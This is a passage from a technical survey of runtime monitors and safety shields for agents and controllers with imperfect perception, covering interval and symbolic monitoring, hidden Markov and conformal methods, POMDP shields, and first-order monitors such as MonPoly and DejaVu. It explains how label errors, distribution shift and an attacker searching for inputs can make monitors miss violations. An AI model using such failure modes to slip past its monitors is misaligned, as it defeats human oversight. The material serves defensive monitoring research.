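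Their monitor has a fourth verdict, "out of model", for observations that no execution allowed by the assumption could have produced. This warns the operator that the assumption is false, but only when the observations contradict it. If the lock doesn't work and another program writes to the folder unseen, the observations still fit the assumption, and the monitor gives the wrong verdict without warning.

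With numerical data, what a monitor can conclude depends on how it represents unknown values. In *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions*, Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez (2022) use the rule that a processor's load, summed over the last three readings, must not exceed 15. The first reading is missing but must lie between 1 and 5, and the next three are 4, 5 and 7.

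After the third reading, the sum lies between 10 and 14. To update it, a program that calculates with intervals adds 7 and subtracts the missing first reading, which gives a range from 12 to 20 and an undecided verdict. A program that keeps the missing value as a symbol *x* calculates

(*x* + 4 + 5) + 7 − *x* = 16,

which is a definite violation. The interval method loses the information that the value it subtracts is the same one it added earlier.

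Symbolic formulas can grow with every unknown value. Kallwies and colleagues prove that a fixed amount of memory is enough to handle purely logical or purely linear arithmetic rules without losing precision. For rules that mix the two, memory use can grow with the length of the trace. In a test on heartbeat recordings, the symbolic monitor recovered after gaps in the data, but interval methods could not recover after even a short one.

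These methods give certain verdicts if their assumptions are true and the true trace is among those the observations allow. With a learned labeller, we can rarely narrow down the possible traces and be sure that the true one is still included. If any label might be wrong, every trace of the same length is possible, and the verdict on any useful rule stays undecided. To conclude more, we need to know how likely the errors are.

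### How label errors add up

Suppose a rule bans some action outright, so that a single wrong label is enough for a false alarm. If each of *n* harmless steps has an independent probability *e* of receiving such a label, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

With *e* = 1% and *n* = 200, this is about 87%, so a labeller that is right 99% of the time causes the monitor to raise an alarm on most harmless runs. The share of harmless runs with an alarm is the monitor's *benign firing rate*. To keep this rate at 1%, the labeller can make only about 5 such errors per 100,000 steps. An agent that makes a call every two seconds takes 1,800 steps per hour, and for an hour-long run the limit falls to about 6 errors per million steps.

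The same arithmetic applies to missed violations. Under the file rule, one false *approve* label permanently turns off the monitor. If 1% of harmless steps receive that label, the monitor is off by step 100 in about 63% of runs. Nobody notices, because the result looks like a legitimate approval. Under the single-use rule, each false approval lets through at most one unapproved deletion.

A monitor can reduce false alarms by requiring two labellers to agree that a violation occurred, but it will then miss more real violations. If the labellers' errors are independent, the false alarm rate falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 per step, and the chance of a false alarm over 200 benign steps falls to about 2%. If each labeller misses 10% of real violations, the monitor misses 19%, because it misses any violation that either labeller misses.

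These figures all assume independent errors, but real errors often have a common cause. Suppose a dirty lens affects one run in ten and causes errors in 10% of that run's steps, while the other runs have none. The average error rate is still 1% per step, but only about 10% of benign runs have a false alarm, compared with 87% when errors are independent. With 200 steps per run, an average error rate of 1% can cause false alarms in as few as 1% of benign runs, if those runs have errors at every step, or as many as 100%, if every run has exactly two errors.

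Correlation between labelling errors within a run tends to reduce the number of runs with false alarms, but it also tends to increase the number of runs in which the labeller misses every violation. A labeller that misses 5% of deletions independently will almost never miss ten in a row. But if it always misses deletions inside scripts, and 5% of agents delete only through scripts, it misses every deletion in those agents' runs. Correlation also makes a second labeller less useful if it shares a camera with the first.

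Engineers should therefore measure the benign firing rate on whole runs instead of calculating it from a per-step rate. If the monitor raises no alarm on 299 independent harmless runs, engineers can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. At a rate of 1%, all 299 runs would pass without an alarm only about 5% of the time. This holds no matter how strongly errors within a run depend on one another, but the test runs must resemble the runs the monitor will be used on.

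### Estimating risk with hidden Markov models

A *hidden Markov model* describes a system whose state is not directly observed. It specifies the probability of each transition between states and of each observation in each state. From the observations so far, a monitor can calculate a belief, which is the probability that the system is currently in each state, and from the belief the risk of a violation within a given number of steps.

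Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, give the example of an autonomous aircraft that approaches a runway while vehicles move around on the ground. Some invented numbers show the calculation. Suppose the model gives a 10% probability that a vehicle is now on the runway. The camera system reports a vehicle 90% of the time when one is there and 5% of the time when none is. If it reports one, the belief that the runway is occupied rises to

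(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.67.

If the risk of a collision is 30% with a vehicle on the runway and 1% without, the estimated risk is

0.67 × 0.3 + 0.33 × 0.01 ≈ 0.20.

The monitor raises an alarm if this exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, it uses the transition probabilities to move the belief forward by one step and waits for the next observation. A model can also represent correlated errors if its states include their cause, such as a dirty lens.

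If the probabilities are exact, this method's estimate has the smallest mean squared error possible given the observations. Skurka and colleagues call the method the ideal monitor. It can still be wrong about a particular landing, because the observations don't reveal everything.

In practice, engineers have to estimate the probabilities from data, and an estimate from a few examples can be far off. Skurka and colleagues therefore use *interval* hidden Markov models, which give a range for each transition probability. The monitor reports the highest risk that any model within these ranges would give. If the range for the 10% in the example is 5% to 15%, the monitor reports a risk of about 23%. As long as the true probabilities lie within the ranges, the monitor never reports a lower risk than the ideal monitor would.

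There are infinitely many models within the ranges, so the monitor cannot try them all. Instead, it treats the probabilities as chosen by an opponent trying to make the risk as high as possible. This turns the task into a standard model-checking problem, and the monitor can decide in polynomial time whether the risk exceeds the threshold.

The ranges start out wide and shrink as data arrive. Take a transition with an initial range of 5% to 95% that counts as much as ten observations. Suppose the system then visits the state 90 times and makes this transition nine times. The new limits are

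(10 × 0.05 + 9) / 100 = 9.5% and (10 × 0.95 + 9) / 100 = 18.5%.

Rarely visited states keep wide ranges, so the monitor overestimates the risk there. The learning procedure searches for observation sequences on which the highest and lowest possible risk are far apart, and collects more data around them. With unlimited data, the monitor converges to the ideal one if the learner starts with the right set of states.

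Skurka and colleagues tested the method on simulated landings, on two robots, one observing the other, and on the game of snakes and ladders, using models with between 101 and 21,520 states. They compared the interval monitor with a plain hidden Markov model, a regression and a neural network with conformal prediction.

In a typical robot scenario, the plain model underestimated the risk in almost half of the runs, while the interval model almost always overestimated it. In a scenario designed to contain very rare states, the plain model sometimes rated highly dangerous situations as low-risk. The interval monitors missed fewer dangerous runs than even the ideal monitor, but raised somewhat more false alarms. The exception was a version of snakes and ladders in which the learner lacked some of the state variables. The convergence guarantee does not apply in that case, and the monitor sometimes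 underestimated the risk.

Both methods without a model did much worse. Skurka and colleagues note that the version of conformal prediction they tested was designed for deterministic systems, so this result is weak evidence against conformal prediction in general.

More cautious monitors take more computing time. In a robot scenario with 2,161 states, an interval monitor needed 20 milliseconds per estimate and a plain one 1.8, though both are fast enough for most vehicles. Large scenarios are a bigger problem. Computation for the largest landing scenario did not finish within 12 hours, and in the next largest, with 10,760 states, all the methods gave estimates that were far from ideal.

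The belief can also come from a learned component, such as a network that estimates the positions of vehicles. In *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues (2023) calculate in advance how safe each state of a simplified model is. At runtime, their monitor averages these values, weighted by the estimated probability of each state. They prove that the monitor never overstates safety if the model is conservative and the state estimator is *calibrated*, which means that states given a probability of 90% are the true state 90% of the time. An overconfident neural network is not calibrated, so the proof does not apply to it even if the model is conservative.

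### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction needs neither a list of states nor transition probabilities. It measures a predictor's errors on past runs and uses them to set a safety margin for new predictions. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023) applies it to signal temporal logic (STL), which expresses rules about how numerical signals behave over time. Each run has a margin for each STL rule, and a negative margin means the run violates the rule. If an aircraft must stay within 40 feet of the centre line and its largest deviation is 30 feet, the margin is 10 feet.

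The method works with any program that predicts how a run will continue, including a neural network:

1. Collect *k* complete runs that played no part in training the predictor.
2. For each run, predict the margin from the first part of the run and subtract the actual margin. The result is the amount by which the prediction was too optimistic.
3. Sort these *k* numbers and choose a permitted failure probability δ. Let *C* be the number in position (*k* + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.
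4. In a new run, subtract *C* from the predicted margin. If the result is positive, the monitor reports that the run will satisfy the rule.

The actual margin is at least the predicted margin minus *C* with a probability of at least 1 − δ. With 99 runs and δ = 5%, *C* is the 95th smallest number. If *C* is 8 feet and the predicted margin is 12 feet, we can be 95% confident that the aircraft will keep a margin of at least 4 feet. If the predicted margin is only 5 feet, the lower bound is −3 feet, so the monitor cannot confirm that the run is safe.

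If the new run comes from the same source as the 99 others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking. The probability that it is among the lowest 95 is therefore at least 95%. This guarantee holds even if the predictor is poor, but *C* is then large and the monitor can give no assurance for many runs. *C* is finite only if there are at least 99 other runs for δ = 1%, or 999 for δ = 0.1%.

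Lindemann and colleagues also describe an indirect version, which first calculates an error bound for each predicted future state and then looks for the worst margin within those bounds. Neither version needs a new predictor for a new rule, but the direct version has to recalculate *C*.

In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) remove that step for rules about the past, which their monitor checks from camera images. Their network predicts the margins of a fixed set of building blocks that can be combined into many rules. Combining the blocks never increases the largest error, so a single calibration covers all of these rules. They also tested a simpler monitor that predicts only the current values and assembles the history from them. In a scenario with pedestrians at a crossroads, the simpler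 monitor gave tighter bounds over short periods, but over long periods the building blocks gave bounds up to four times tighter.

The guarantee of 95% is an average over all runs, and it may not hold for a particular kind of run. If the bound fails in 1% of daytime runs and 41% of night-time runs, and one run in ten takes place at night, the overall failure rate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%,

exactly as promised. A similar problem affects the monitor's positive verdicts. At most 5% of all runs can receive a false assurance, but if the monitor gives an assurance in only 10% of runs, up to half of these may be false. The guarantee also applies to one check per run. If the monitor repeats the check at every step, the permitted failures add up much as label errors do, unless the calibration covers all the steps together.

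The most serious weakness is the requirement that new runs come from the same source as the old ones. Lindemann and colleagues assume independent runs from one fixed distribution. The ranking argument needs only the slightly weaker assumption that the runs are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of old and new runs is equally likely. An update to the agent breaks this condition, as does an attacker who looks for inputs on which the predictor overestimates safety. The monitor itself can also break it if its alarms lead the agent to choose different actions, because later runs then no longer resemble the calibration data. In that case, engineers have to collect new runs with the monitor switched on.

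## What can a shield guarantee when perception makes mistakes?

A shield looks up the current state in a table and permits the actions listed there. If a neural network supplies the state, a single misreading can cause the shield to permit an unsafe action even when the table is correct. Suppose the delivery drone is in cell 4D, next to the building. The shield permits only flying north there, because a drone flying east would hit the building unless a gust carried it past. In 4E, one cell further north, both moves are safe. If the camera network reports 4E while the drone is still in 4D, the shield permits flying east, and the drone may crash.

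A more accurate network makes such crashes rarer but guarantees nothing. To give a guarantee, the shield needs models of both perception and the environment.

### Partially observable decision processes

The usual model is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), which is a hidden Markov model with actions. It gives the probability *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) that action *a* leads from state *s* to state *s*′, and the probability *Z*(*o* | *s*) that perception outputs observation *o* in state *s*. For a camera network, *o* is the state the network outputs, and *Z* is a table of its error rates.

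The agent cannot see the state, so it works with a belief *b*. After action *a* and observation *o*, the new belief is

*b*′(*s*′) = *Z*(*o* | *s*′) · Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) *b*(*s*) / *N*,

where the sum runs over all previous states *s*, and *N* makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose 4D and 4E are equally likely before the latest image, and the network reports 4E in 90% of images taken in 4E and in 20% of images taken in 4D. A report of 4E then raises the probability that the drone is in 4E to about 0.82. A shield could permit flying east if this probability reaches some threshold. But the calculation requires exact error rates, which nobody knows for a neural network. A shield can either do without the probabilities or work with upper and lower limits on them.

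### Tracking only which states are possible

Carr and colleagues' 2022 shield works without them. It tracks the *support* of the belief, the set of states with a probability above zero. After each step, the new support contains every state that the agent could have reached from the old support by taking the action and in which it could have received the observation. The shield permits an action only if the agent can still avoid harm with certainty from every support that might follow. In the example, the support is {4D, 4E}, so the shield permits flying north and blocks flying east.

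For absolute guarantees, the probabilities make no difference. If an agent can avoid harm with certainty from one belief, it can do so from every belief with the same support (the set of states with nonzero probability). The shield therefore needs only a list of the possible transitions and observations. For a rule that only forbids certain states, the list can include transitions that never happen. If the rule also requires the agent to reach a goal, the list must be exact.

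Carr and colleagues tested the shield in six small grid worlds. Over 5,000 training episodes with one standard learning algorithm, an unshielded agent broke the safety rule in 3,153 episodes on average, and a shielded agent never did. Telling the agent which states were possible, without restricting its actions, was not enough to keep it safe. When the researchers switched the shield off suddenly after 1,000 episodes, the agent committed 1,867 violations during training, compared with 27 when they phased it out.

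An agent can sometimes regain blocked actions by gathering information. In one of the worlds, it has to escape from a faster robot and can scan the whole grid instead of moving. At one point, the shield blocked two of its moves because the robot might have been nearby. The agent's scan then reduced the number of possible states.

A neural network's errors can make this shield useless. A network may occasionally mistake almost any state for almost any other, so an observation rules out very little and the support stays large. The shield also treats a state with probability 0.0001 like one with probability 0.49. For example, if an aircraft is almost certainly at the left edge of the runway but has a tiny chance of being at the right edge, the shield blocks steering left because of the likely state and steering right because of the unlikely one. When going straight is also unsafe, the shield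 blocks every action.

### Splitting the model to reduce the cost

Support-based shields also require a lot of computation. A model with *n* states has 2ⁿ − 1 possible supports, which is more than 10¹⁵ for 50 states. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) therefore divides the model into parts, such as the four quadrants of a grid, and computes a shield for each.

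Each part also includes the states just across its border, so its shield can block an exit that leads directly into a forbidden state. The neighbouring shield covers what happens after that. If the possible states lie in two quadrants, each quadrant's shield checks its own share, and the agent may take only actions that both shields permit. The researchers prove that the combination never lets the agent enter a forbidden state, provided the parts cover every state and every possible starting point.

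In the largest version of a game where the agent must catch a robot before it leaves the grid, the model had 49,235 states. Computing a single shield did not finish within 28 hours, but computing the smaller shields took 77 minutes in total. The researchers describe the overall gain as two orders of magnitude, but where their results list the sizes of both models, the largest gain is about fivefold, from 9,690 states to 49,235.

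Agents with the smaller shields never violated the safety rule, but they reached their goal in 75% of training runs, compared with 90% for agents with a single shield. After training, both reached it in 95%. The researchers chose the divisions by hand and leave an automatic method to future work. Splitting the model also does not solve the problem of the unlikely state, because each part still ignores probabilities.

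### Limits on the error rates

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) keeps the probabilities but allows for errors in estimating them. It assumes that engineers know exactly how actions change the state and estimate *Z* from a finite set of labelled images.

For each state and each possible observation, they compute a *Clopper–Pearson interval*. Suppose the network gives a certain output in *k* of *n* images of a state. The lower limit is the rate at which *k* or more such outputs would have a probability of only α/2. The upper limit is the rate at which *k* or fewer would have that probability. The interval contains the true rate with a probability of at least 1 − α, even for small samples. With α = 5%:

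| Images of the state | Images with this output | Interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 82.4% to 95.1% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 88.0% to 91.8% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% to 3.6% |

The last row matters for safety. If the network never mistook 4D for 4E in 100 images, a plain estimate would put the probability of this mistake at zero, while the interval extends up to 3.6%.

The guarantee requires all the intervals to be correct. The probability that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of their individual error probabilities. A model with 16 states and 16 observations has 256 intervals, so for 95% confidence in all of them, each can have an error probability of only about 0.02%. This stricter requirement raises the upper limit in the last row from 3.6% to 8.8%.

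### Pushing a set of beliefs forward

If the error rates are known only up to an interval, the same observations can lead to many different beliefs. The shield has to consider all of them:

1. Before the system runs, engineers compute an ordinary shield, which lists the permitted actions for each true state.
2. At runtime, the new shield stores a lower and an upper limit for the probability of each state. Together these limits describe a set of beliefs.
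3. After each action and observation, it computes new limits that cover every belief in the old set and every combination of error rates within the intervals.
4. For each action, it adds up the probabilities of the states in which the ordinary shield permits that action. The action's score is the lowest total that any belief in the set gives.
5. It permits the action if the score is at least a threshold β.

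The third step is the hard one because the exact set of possible beliefs can have a shape whose number of corners grows exponentially with time. Scarbro and Mangal therefore enclose it in a simpler set and find each limit with a *linear program*, a standard type of optimisation problem in which all the formulas are linear.

The belief update is not linear because it multiplies an uncertain belief by an uncertain error rate, then divides by *N*, which also depends on the unknowns. The method replaces the product with linear inequalities that every possible product satisfies, and removes the division by rescaling the variables. The resulting set contains every possible belief and perhaps some impossible ones. These extra beliefs can only lower a score, so they may cause the shield to block a safe action but never to permit one that the exact calculation would block.

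### An example with two states

Scarbro and Mangal illustrate the update with a system that has two states and stays in the same one. The belief in state 1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Perception can output *o* or *ō*, with these intervals:

| | Probability of *o* | Probability of *ō* |
|---|---|---|
| In state 1 | 0.65 to 0.95 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| In state 2 | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.60 to 0.80 |

The two probabilities in each row must add up to 1, which narrows the intervals. In state 1, the probability of *ō* is between 0.1 and 0.3, so the probability of *o* must be between 0.7 and 0.9. In state 2, the probability of *o* must be between 0.2 and 0.4.

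Now perception outputs *o*. Let *b* be the old belief in state 1, and let *w*₁ and *w*₂ be the probabilities of *o* in the two states. The new belief in state 1 is

*b w*₁ / (*b w*₁ + (1 − *b*) *w*₂).

It is lowest when *b* and *w*₁ are as small as possible and *w*₂ is as large as possible:

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 7/13 ≈ 0.538.

The opposite choices give the highest value:

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 27/31 ≈ 0.871.

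Suppose an action is safe only in state 1. Its score is 7/13, so a threshold of 0.6 blocks it and a threshold of 0.5 permits it. A shield that used only the midpoint of each range would calculate a belief of 0.73 and permit the action at either threshold. A support-based shield would block it regardless of the threshold, because state 2 remains possible.

More evidence can change the decision. If perception outputs *o* again, the lower limit rises from 0.54 to 0.67, and the action passes the threshold of 0.6.

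### A guarantee with two layers

The inner layer of the guarantee concerns the running system and assumes that all the true error rates lie within their intervals. If the new shield permits an action, the ordinary shield would permit it in the true state with probability at least β. Let γ be the lowest probability that an action permitted by the ordinary shield keeps the system in its safe set for one more step. Each step is then safe with probability at least βγ, and *H* steps in a row are safe with probability at least (βγ)^*H*.

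The outer layer concerns the labelled images. With a probability of at least λ, the images yield intervals that contain all the true error rates. Together, the two layers say that

Pr[ Pr(safe for *H* steps) ≥ (βγ)^*H* ] ≥ λ,

where the outer probability is over the choice of images and the inner one is over what happens in a run.

The inner bound falls quickly as runs get longer. With β = 0.95 and γ = 1, it guarantees only a 36% probability of staying safe for 20 steps. Raising that to 99% would require a β of about 0.9995, and few actions would reach that threshold with a noisy camera.

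The experiments use intervals with α = 5%. If that figure applies to each interval separately, the simple sum gives no outer guarantee for a model with 256 intervals, because 256 × 5% is far more than 100%.

### Experiments on four tasks

Scarbro and Mangal compared five shields on four simulated tasks:

- *TaxiNet* has 16 states and 16 observations. An aircraft must follow the centre line of a runway. The error rates come from a real network for this task.
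- *Obstacle* has 50 states but only 3 observations. An agent must cross a grid without hitting obstacles.
- *CartPole* has 82 states and 82 observations. A controller must balance a pole on a moving cart.
- *Refuel* has 344 states and 29 observations. A vehicle must avoid obstacles and must not run out of fuel. The researchers hid the signals that would reveal a crash or an empty tank.

A controller trained by reinforcement learning proposed actions, and the shield replaced any it blocked with a random permitted action. A run *failed* if it reached an unsafe state and got *stuck* if the shield blocked every action. The table gives the percentage of 200 runs that failed, followed by the percentage that got stuck. Where a shield has a threshold, the figures are for the threshold that gave the fewest failures.

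| Shield | TaxiNet | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest observation only | 8.5 / 91.5 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 97.5 |
| Support-based | 9 / 91 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | too large |
| Single belief | 35.5 / 15.5 | 16 / 52.5 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 84 |
| Sample of beliefs | 26.5 / 26.5 | 8.5 / 86 | 0.5 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| Interval method | 25.5 / 21.5 | 5.5 / 80.5 | too large | too large |

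The single-belief shield treats the estimated error rates as exact. The sampling shield tracks up to 500 of the possible beliefs, so it may miss the worst one and has no guarantee.

On TaxiNet, the support-based shield had no starting point from which it could guarantee safety, and none of its runs finished safely, compared with 53% for the interval method. On both tasks where the interval method could run, it also failed less often than the single-belief shield. The pattern was similar when the researchers searched within the intervals for the error rates that caused the most failures. On TaxiNet, the interval method then failed in 27% of runs and the single-belief shield in 37.5%.

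This advantage may be smaller than it looks. In a separate series of TaxiNet runs, which also used unfavourable error rates but varied the width of the intervals, the interval method's lowest failure rate was 27%, compared with 29.5% for the single-belief shield. The interval method got stuck in 19.5% of those runs and the single-belief shield in 0.5%.

The better choice depends on the consequences of getting stuck. With thresholds chosen to maximise safe completions, the single-belief shield finished 63% of TaxiNet runs safely and the interval method 53%. On Obstacle, the figures were 42% and 31%. An aircraft on the ground can stop and call for help, so the interval method's extra caution may be worthwhile. A drone in flight needs a fallback action such as landing, and the extra caution helps only if that action is safe.

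CartPole needs no sophisticated shield, because one observation almost identifies the state. On Refuel, the shield that used only the latest observation did best when the threshold was low, finishing 97% of runs safely, while the single-belief shield finished at most 62%. The experiments include no runs without a shield, so they don't show how much of that success is due to the controller.

The observed failure rates are well below the limit that the guarantee allows. On TaxiNet with β = 0.9, the formula guarantees that at least 12% of runs avoid failure, and 74.5% did. The other quarter left the safe region, which Scarbro and Mangal attribute mostly to the difficulty of the task, because several positions remain plausible after one noisy reading and a shield cannot recover information that the camera did not provide.

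### Computing time

On TaxiNet, the interval method took 83 milliseconds per decision, the sampling shield 21 milliseconds and the single-belief shield about 9 microseconds. All three are fast enough for a controller that acts ten times per second, but the interval method's computation time grows quickly with the size of the model. It solves two linear programs per state to find the new limits, so 16 states require 32 programs, and the 344 states of Refuel would require 688 larger ones. The interval method was already impractical for the 82 states of CartPole. The sampling shield could handle Refuel, at 384 milliseconds per decision.

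The simplified set of beliefs also makes the shield more cautious than necessary. On TaxiNet, an action's score averaged about 0.05 below the lowest score among sampled beliefs. The true gap is probably smaller, because the samples can miss the worst belief.

### Shields based on conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a simpler way to allow for perception errors. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025), the network outputs a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield permits an action only if it is safe in every state in the set. This method needs no table of error rates and no record of earlier observations.

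Raising the confidence level makes the sets larger, and the shield then runs out of actions more often. Scarbro and Mangal compared this shield with theirs on a version of TaxiNet with simulated camera images:

| Shield | Failed | Stuck | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, 99.5% confidence | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Conformal, 95% confidence | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Interval method | 32% | 46% | 22% |
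| Single belief | 47% | 15% | 38% |

The conformal shield either stopped almost every run or let most of them fail. One likely reason is that it discards the history. If an aircraft was on the left a moment ago, it is very unlikely to be on the far right now, but a shield based only on the latest image cannot use this information.

### Information that perception discards

Some robots plan with a *latent state*, a list of numbers that a network computes from camera images, instead of a state that people defined. A safety filter can check each action against this latent state. According to *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), such filters are designed on the assumption that the latent state contains everything the safety rule depends on. If the network maps a safe situation and a dangerous one to the same numbers, every filter using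 them must treat both situations the same way.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure how many safe actions a filter must refuse in order to accept no dangerous ones. They take recorded actions with known outcomes and group those with similar latent states and similar actions into cells. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions that lie in a cell with at least one dangerous action. If 1,000 of the recorded actions were safe and 200 of these share a cell with a dangerous one, the overlap is 20%. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no dangerous action in the data must refuse at least these 200 safe actions.

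A filter that makes finer distinctions within a cell can do better, but no filter can separate situations with identical latent states. A second network that reads the same images can recover information the first one discarded, but not information missing from the images. In a navigation task, Mootz and colleagues found the lowest overlap when they trained a separate network only on safety labels. With the same limit on accepting dangerous actions, this design also refused the fewest safe ones.

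### Two kinds of distribution shift

All these guarantees rely on data collected before deployment, and two kinds of change can make that data misleading. In what Scarbro and Mangal call *control-based shift*, a new control policy leads the system into different states, but the network's error rates in each state stay the same. In a *deployment shift*, the error rates change, for example because it rains.

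A conformal guarantee is an average over states, so a new policy that visits different states can break it. Suppose the reported set contains the true position in 99% of images from the middle of the runway and in 60% of images from near the edge. If 90% of the calibration images come from the middle, the average is 95%. A policy that spends half its time near the edge reduces the average to about 80%, although the network has not changed.

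Adding a shield changes the policy too. Scarbro and colleagues acknowledge that their calibration data come from a system that acts at random without a shield. They suggest collecting new data with the shield on, recalibrating, and repeating this several times, but they have not tested whether this restores the guarantee. The conformal bound of Mootz and colleagues has the same weakness.

Methods that use a separate error rate for each state avoid this problem, because it doesn't matter how often the system visits the state.

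| Method | New control policy | Changed error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal sets | Guarantee can fail | Guarantee can fail |
| Single belief | Error model still applies | Error model is wrong |
| Support-based | Guarantee holds | Holds unless a mistake occurs that the model treats as impossible |
| Interval method | Guarantee holds | Holds while the rates stay within their intervals |

The interval method allows the error rates to vary from step to step within their intervals, but the width of an interval depends on the number of images, not on how much the weather might change. If the network's accuracy in a given state fell from 90% to 83%, it would still lie within an interval based on 100 images, but it would fall outside one based on 1,000, and the guarantee would no longer hold. More data therefore makes the shield less restrictive but also less tolerant of change, unless engineers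 widen the intervals. The intervals don't cover objects of a class that was missing from the model.

Even the protection against new policies depends on how engineers define the states. TaxiNet divides the distance from the centre line into five ranges and treats all positions within a range as one state. If the network makes more mistakes at the outer end of a range, a policy that keeps the aircraft there raises the error rate for that state.

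Errors with a common cause, such as a dirty lens, create a similar problem. The belief update treats repeated readings as independent evidence, so ten repetitions of the same wrong reading would lead the shield to assign almost all probability to the wrong position. Engineers could add the lens's condition to the state, but they would need labelled images from dirty cameras to estimate its effect.

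## What happens when the possible events cannot be listed in advance?

A finite alphabet can fail in three ways. Events may carry data, such as file names or payees, with infinitely many possible values. Signals such as speed and position vary continuously. The world may also contain kinds of things that the labeller has no name for. Richer temporal logics can handle the data and, with some limits, the signals. No logic can describe an event that nobody has thought of, so engineers need a way to detect new kinds of events and a policy for responding to them.

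### Rules about particular objects

Suppose a person approves the deletion of file *a* and the agent then deletes file *b*. The labeller reports *approve, delete*, and the monitor for the file rule reports permanent satisfaction after the first event. What the person wanted was a rule with a variable for the file:

G ∀*x* (*delete*(*x*) → P *approve*(*x*))

The symbol ∀*x* means "for every *x*". With *x* = *b*, the rule fails at the second event, and no later event can undo the failure. The trace *approve*(*a*), *delete*(*b*) is therefore a bad prefix of this rule, although the propositional monitor has just classified the same run as permanently safe.

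Using a separate pair of propositions for each file works only if all the files are known in advance, and an agent can create files with new names. First-order temporal logic doesn't need a list of files because it allows variables. In *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*, Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017) treat an event as a name, such as *delete*, from a finite set, together with values, such as "report.txt", from an infinite set.

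MonPoly checks live event streams or recorded logs. Where the propositional monitor has a single bit, MonPoly has tables like those in a database. The user gives it the negation of the rule,

*delete*(*x*) AND NOT ONCE *approve*(*x*),

and it computes the values of *x* that satisfy this formula at each step. Every such value is a violation. It works upwards from the smallest subformulas and stores intermediate results for later steps. For the file rule, it has to remember only which files have an approval:

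| Event | Stored table | Reported violation |
|---|---|---|
| *approve*(*a*) | *a* | none |
| *delete*(*b*) | *a* | *b* |
| *approve*(*b*) | *a*, *b* | none |
| *delete*(*b*) | *a*, *b* | none |

MonPoly's report includes the file's name, which a propositional monitor cannot provide. MonPoly also keeps monitoring after the first violation, so an auditor gets a report of every violation.

The single-use rule can also have a variable for the file. *First Order Temporal Logic Monitoring with BDDs*, by Havelund, Peled and Ulus, uses a rule of the same form, under which a program may close a file only if it has opened the file and not closed it since. With the single-use rule, each deletion removes a row from the table, so the table contains only unused approvals, whereas with the original rule it never shrinks.

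### Keeping the tables finite

A carelessly written formula can require an infinite table. For example, NOT ONCE *approve*(*x*) by itself is true of the infinitely many file names that nobody has approved. If the formula also requires *delete*(*x*), the monitor only needs to check the names in the current event. MonPoly therefore accepts a negation with free variables only where another part of the formula supplies a finite set of candidates. Database query languages have similar restrictions. MonPoly can check a formula before monitoring starts because the check depends only on the formula's form.

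Some natural formulas fail this check. Basin and colleagues give the rule that a manager must approve every published report within six days. If the negated formula leaves the manager as a free variable, it asks which manager failed to approve the report, and the answer includes every possible name. The user has to rewrite it by hand as

*publish*(*r*) AND NOT EVENTUALLY[0,6] EXISTS *m*. *approve*(*m*, *r*),

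which asks only which report has no approval. This rule looks ahead, so its verdict can take six days. MonPoly rejects operators that look ahead without a time limit, because it might have to wait forever.

DejaVu, a tool by Havelund and colleagues, permits negation anywhere because it stores sets differently. It numbers values in order of appearance and writes the numbers in binary. If *a*, *b* and *c* have the codes 000, 001 and 010, the set {*a*, *c*} consists of the codes whose first and last bits are 0. DejaVu stores such conditions as binary decision diagrams (BDDs), which are compressed flow charts of yes-or-no questions about individual bits. To negate a set, it swaps "yes" and "no" at the end of the chart. The code 111 stands for all values that have not appeared yet, so "every file except *a*" has a finite description. With 20 bits per variable, DejaVu can distinguish about a million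 values.

Havelund and colleagues compared MonPoly and DejaVu in 2017. One rule lets a user access a file only while the user is logged in and the file is open. On a log of 1.1 million events, MonPoly took about 16 hours to check this rule and DejaVu took 37 seconds. On a rule about the order of items in a queue, MonPoly checked about 10,000 events in 19 minutes, while DejaVu stopped with an error. The test logs recorded a great many files and sessions being opened before any were closed, which puts unusual strain on storage. In exchange for its speed, DejaVu has no efficient way to test whether one amount is larger than another, though it can test whether two values are equal.

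Tools this complicated can contain errors. In *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, Schneider, Basin and colleagues used a proof assistant to prove a monitor correct and extracted a working program, VeriMon, from the proof. Kekatos and colleagues ran MonPoly, VeriMon and DejaVu on the STAC attacks, and all three raised alarms on the same runs. They chose MonPoly as their main tool because their rules about payees and recipients compare arbitrary strings and some other rules have time limits.

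### Memory and time windows

A propositional monitor needs a fixed amount of memory, whereas a first-order monitor may have to store more and more values as the trace grows, as *Efficient runtime verification of first order temporal properties* points out. A time window can limit this growth. In

*delete*(*x*) AND NOT ONCE[0,24h] *approve*(*x*),

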